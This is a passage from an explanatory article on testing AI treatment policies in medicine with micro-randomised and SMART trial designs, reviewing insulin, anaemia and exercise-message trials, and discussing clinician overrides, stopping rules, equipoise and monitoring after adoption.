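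Both designs are still rare. Of the 54 randomised trials in the review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, 36 were ordinary parallel-group trials, four were cluster trials and four were crossover trials.

### Micro-randomised trials

When an action is frequent and carries little risk, investigators can randomise it every time, in a design called a micro-randomised trial. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes PEARL, a study of phone messages that encourage people to walk, which included such a trial. In one group, the software picked each day's message at random from six themes and sent it in the morning or the afternoon, for 60 days. A hundred people in such a group would produce 6,000 randomised decisions. Analysts can then estimate how each kind of message affects step counts over the next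 24 hours, and whether the effect fades as people get used to the messages.

Repeatedly randomising a patient's treatment works when the outcome follows soon after each action and a bad choice does little harm. Vasopressin is a poor candidate because each patient has only one survival outcome, perhaps weeks later, and randomising the drug on and off every hour would be dangerous.

### SMART trials

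A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART), which randomises patients again at later stages, is a better choice for a few major decisions in sequence. Montoya, Kosorok and colleagues (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, use the term "embedded regimes" for the strategies that such a trial can compare.

The two-stage example from earlier makes a small SMART. Chance assigns 1,000 patients to drug A or drug B. Responders continue unchanged, and chance decides whether each non-responder escalates or continues. With the same survival rates as before, the results are:

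| First drug | Responded? | Second step | Patients | Survivors | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Continue | 200 | 180 | 2 |
| A | No | Escalate | 150 | 90 | 4 |
| A | No | Continue | 150 | 75 | 4 |
| B | Yes | Continue | 300 | 270 | 2 |
| B | No | Escalate | 100 | 60 | 4 |
| B | No | Continue | 100 | 50 | 4 |

The trial contains four embedded strategies, which start with A or B and then either escalate or continue treatment for non-responders. The AI policy is to start with B and escalate for non-responders. Of the 400 patients whose treatment fits this policy, 330 (82.5%) survived. That rate overestimates survival under the policy, because the 400 include all the responders on B but only half of the non-responders.

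The weights correct the imbalance. A responder had a 1/2 chance of getting treatment that fits the strategy, since only the first drug was random, and so has a weight of 2. A non-responder had to get the right assignment twice, with a chance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and so has a weight of 4. The estimated survival rates are:

- B, then escalate for non-responders (the AI policy): (270 × 2 + 60 × 4) / 1,000 = 78%
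- B, then continue: (270 × 2 + 50 × 4) / 1,000 = 74%
- A, then escalate for non-responders (the protocol): (180 × 2 + 90 × 4) / 1,000 = 72%
- A, then continue: (180 × 2 + 75 × 4) / 1,000 = 66%

These are the true values. The arithmetic is the same as for importance weights from old records, but here the investigators set the probabilities, so they don't need a model of doctors' choices, and frailty can't have influenced who got which treatment. The 300 responders on B count towards both B strategies, so any comparison of those two has to allow for the overlap.

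Testing four strategies at once makes the comparison between the AI policy and the protocol less precise. With 1,000 patients, the margin of error on the 6-point gap between them is about 7 points. A trial of just those two strategies, with 500 patients each, would have a margin of about 5.4 points.

Real SMARTs can be more elaborate, as in ADAPT-R, a trial of ways to keep people with HIV in care that Montoya and colleagues describe. It randomised patients to text messages, transport vouchers or standard care. Patients who then missed a visit by 14 days or more were randomised again to one of three further options, and those who did well on messages or vouchers were randomised to continue or stop. This design contains 15 embedded strategies. A patient who missed a visit has a weight of 3 × 3 = 9, one who did well on messages or vouchers 3 × 2 = 6, and one who did well on standard care 3.

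An AI policy that uses 50 measurements won't be one of the strategies embedded in a SMART. Analysts can still estimate the policy's value from the patients whose random assignments matched it, or run Q-learning on the trial's data. But with two options per stage, only about one patient in 1,000 would match the policy through ten randomised stages, so a SMART can't evaluate hourly decisions.

### Trials completed so far

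Three trials published in 2025 and 2026 tested learned rules for repeated decisions. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, studied insulin doses. Lim, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Computer-assisted prescription of erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in patients undergoing maintenance hemodialysis*, studied drugs for the anaemia of kidney failure. The third trial, PEARL, was the only one to use reinforcement learning.

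| Trial | People randomised | Comparison | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | 149 | Senior physicians | Share of time with glucose in the target range over five days | 76.4% with AI, 73.6% with physicians |
| Lim and colleagues | 124 | Doctors following guidelines | Haemoglobin close to 11 grams per decilitre | One of four AI models was no worse than the doctors |
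| PEARL | 13,463 | No messages, random messages or a fixed rule | Change in daily steps after two months | 210 more steps than no messages; no significant difference from the other two |

In the insulin trial, the interval for the difference between the AI and the physicians ran from 2.7 points worse for the AI to 8.0 points better. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 6 points, so the AI met their standard for being no worse than the physicians. The trial didn't show that the AI was better, and five days of glucose readings are weak evidence about long-term health.

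The anaemia trial comes closest to comparing AI with protocol, but its design makes the result hard to interpret. Lim and colleagues tested the four models one after another in the same patients, with three assessments each, and assumed that doses from one assessment had no effect on the next. Haemoglobin takes weeks to respond to these drugs, and the assessments were about two weeks apart. The only model to pass was the one tested first, so earlier doses may have worsened the later models' results.

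The PEARL trial shows why the comparison group matters. After one month, people who received AI-chosen messages walked 218 more steps a day than people who received random ones, but by the second month the difference was no longer statistically significant. The AI-chosen messages still looked effective when compared with no messages. The result is also less certain than the trial's size suggests, because the main analysis included only 7,711 of the 13,463 participants and the team registered the trial retrospectively.

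None of the three tested survival. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) found ten randomised trials of AI or other decision software, with about 100,000 patients. Eight improved some measure of the care process, such as following a protocol. Only two reported fewer deaths, and both tested systems that predict which patients are in danger, not policies that choose a treatment.

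In a recent sepsis trial, an AI gave physicians feedback on whether they had met a standard set of treatment steps. Clinical Trials Arena reported that among 301 patients, compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but the feedback had no significant effect on deaths within 30 days. A trial that small could easily miss a real benefit, but better compliance alone does not show that patients benefited.

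### What overrides do to the comparison

Doctors can reject the advice in most trials of this kind, including VASSPR, so the trials measure the effect of offering it rather than the value of the AI policy. Zhao describes the result as a joint human–AI policy and recommends recording how the software presents its advice, how long doctors take to respond and when they override it.

Suppose the AI policy lowers mortality by 8 percentage points in three-quarters of departures and raises it by 8 points in the other quarter. Following it every time would lower mortality by 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 8 = 4 points. If doctors override a random quarter of the recommendations, the benefit falls to 3 points, and the trial needs about 4,100 patients per group instead of 2,300. If they override exactly the harmful quarter, the benefit rises to 6 points. Because the same AI can produce all three results, a trial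 in one hospital may not predict the benefit in another where doctors respond differently.

The main analysis should keep every patient in the group to which they were randomly assigned, including those whose doctors overrode the advice. Comparing only the patients whose doctors accepted the advice with the control group would bring back the confounding that randomisation removed, for example if doctors reject early vasopressin for patients who look frail. Investigators who also want to estimate the effect of the treatment itself can use the random assignment as an instrumental variable, if the advice affected patients only by changing that treatment.

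In the insulin trial, physicians adopted 752 of the AI's 760 recommendations, so the trial nearly tested what happens when doctors always follow the AI. But a high acceptance rate doesn't mean that doctors accepted many departures, because they may have planned the same doses anyway. Investigators can check this by asking doctors to record what they intend to do before they see the AI's recommendation.

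Acceptance can also change over time. Doctors who get too many alerts may start to ignore them. The 2026 paper on repeated exposure to algorithms models this fatigue as part of the effect a trial should measure. A short trial could overstate the benefit if enthusiasm fades, or understate it if doctors need time to trust the system.

According to *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy*, under the CONSORT-AI reporting standard a report should include the AI's version, its inputs, how it handles errors, and the part people played in the decisions. Readers can judge these details only if they are reported.

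### When to stop, and whether to start

Patients in a trial need protection in case the AI's recommendations are dangerous. Lim and colleagues had a second doctor review every dose without knowing whether it came from the AI or a physician. If the dose risked pushing haemoglobin outside a safe range, the second doctor replaced it. The trial would have ended if such failures had exceeded 5% at any assessment or overall, but they never did.

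A rule like this can also stop a trial by chance. If the limit applied to the 62 patients in the AI group alone, four failures at one assessment would have exceeded it. With a true failure rate of 3%, four or more would occur about 12% of the time, and over 12 assessments the trial would have had about a three-in-four chance of stopping. Early signs of success can also be due to chance. Testing the results five times during a trial, each time at the 5% level, raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. Trials usually address this by setting much stricter limits for early analyses and having an independent committee apply them.

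Randomising patients is ethically justified by equipoise, real uncertainty among experts about which option is better. Peake and Macdonald (2026) justified ARISE FLUIDS, a trial in Australia and New Zealand, by arguing that equipoise existed between giving more fluid and starting blood-pressure drugs early in septic shock. Many AI recommendations that depart from sepsis protocols concern decisions like this, but there is no such equipoise about replacing norepinephrine with dopamine.

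The blinded review can help decide which departures to randomise. If specialists consider both the AI's choice and the protocol's reasonable for a type of patient, the trial can randomise those patients between the two. If nearly all the specialists reject the AI's choice as dangerous, the trial should exclude it, but the results will then apply only to the AI's policy with such choices removed.

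### Monitoring after adoption

If the trial succeeds and the hospital adopts the AI, the evidence can still go out of date as patients, staff and treatments change. Zhao recommends tracking the AI's recommendations, doctors' overrides, patients' outcomes and the quality of the data, and reviewing or withdrawing the system if they shift. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* adds that monitoring should be able to trigger a new trial, and that hospitals need explicit rules for approving updates. The trial's result may not apply to a retrained model.

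The AI's influence makes the new records harder to learn from. Suppose the AI recommends departing from the protocol for 1,000 patients a year, and doctors follow it for 950 of them. The other 50 had doctors who saw a reason to refuse, and that reason may not be in the records. If more of those 50 die, the AI's advice will look good even if it makes no difference. The new records would also include very few patients who received the protocol's action. Retraining the AI on these records would mostly teach it to repeat its earlier advice.

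Hospitals can keep learning by continuing to randomise a small share of departures. If 10% are randomly assigned the protocol's action, the 1,000 departures give a comparison of 900 patients with 100. At 40% mortality, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the comparison could reliably detect only a very large increase in deaths. Pooling data from ten hospitals of the same size would reduce the margin to about 3 points. Continued randomisation is hard to justify if the trial has already shown that the AI saves lives, but it suits departures whose benefit is still uncertain. It could also help test updates that change the AI's recommendations.
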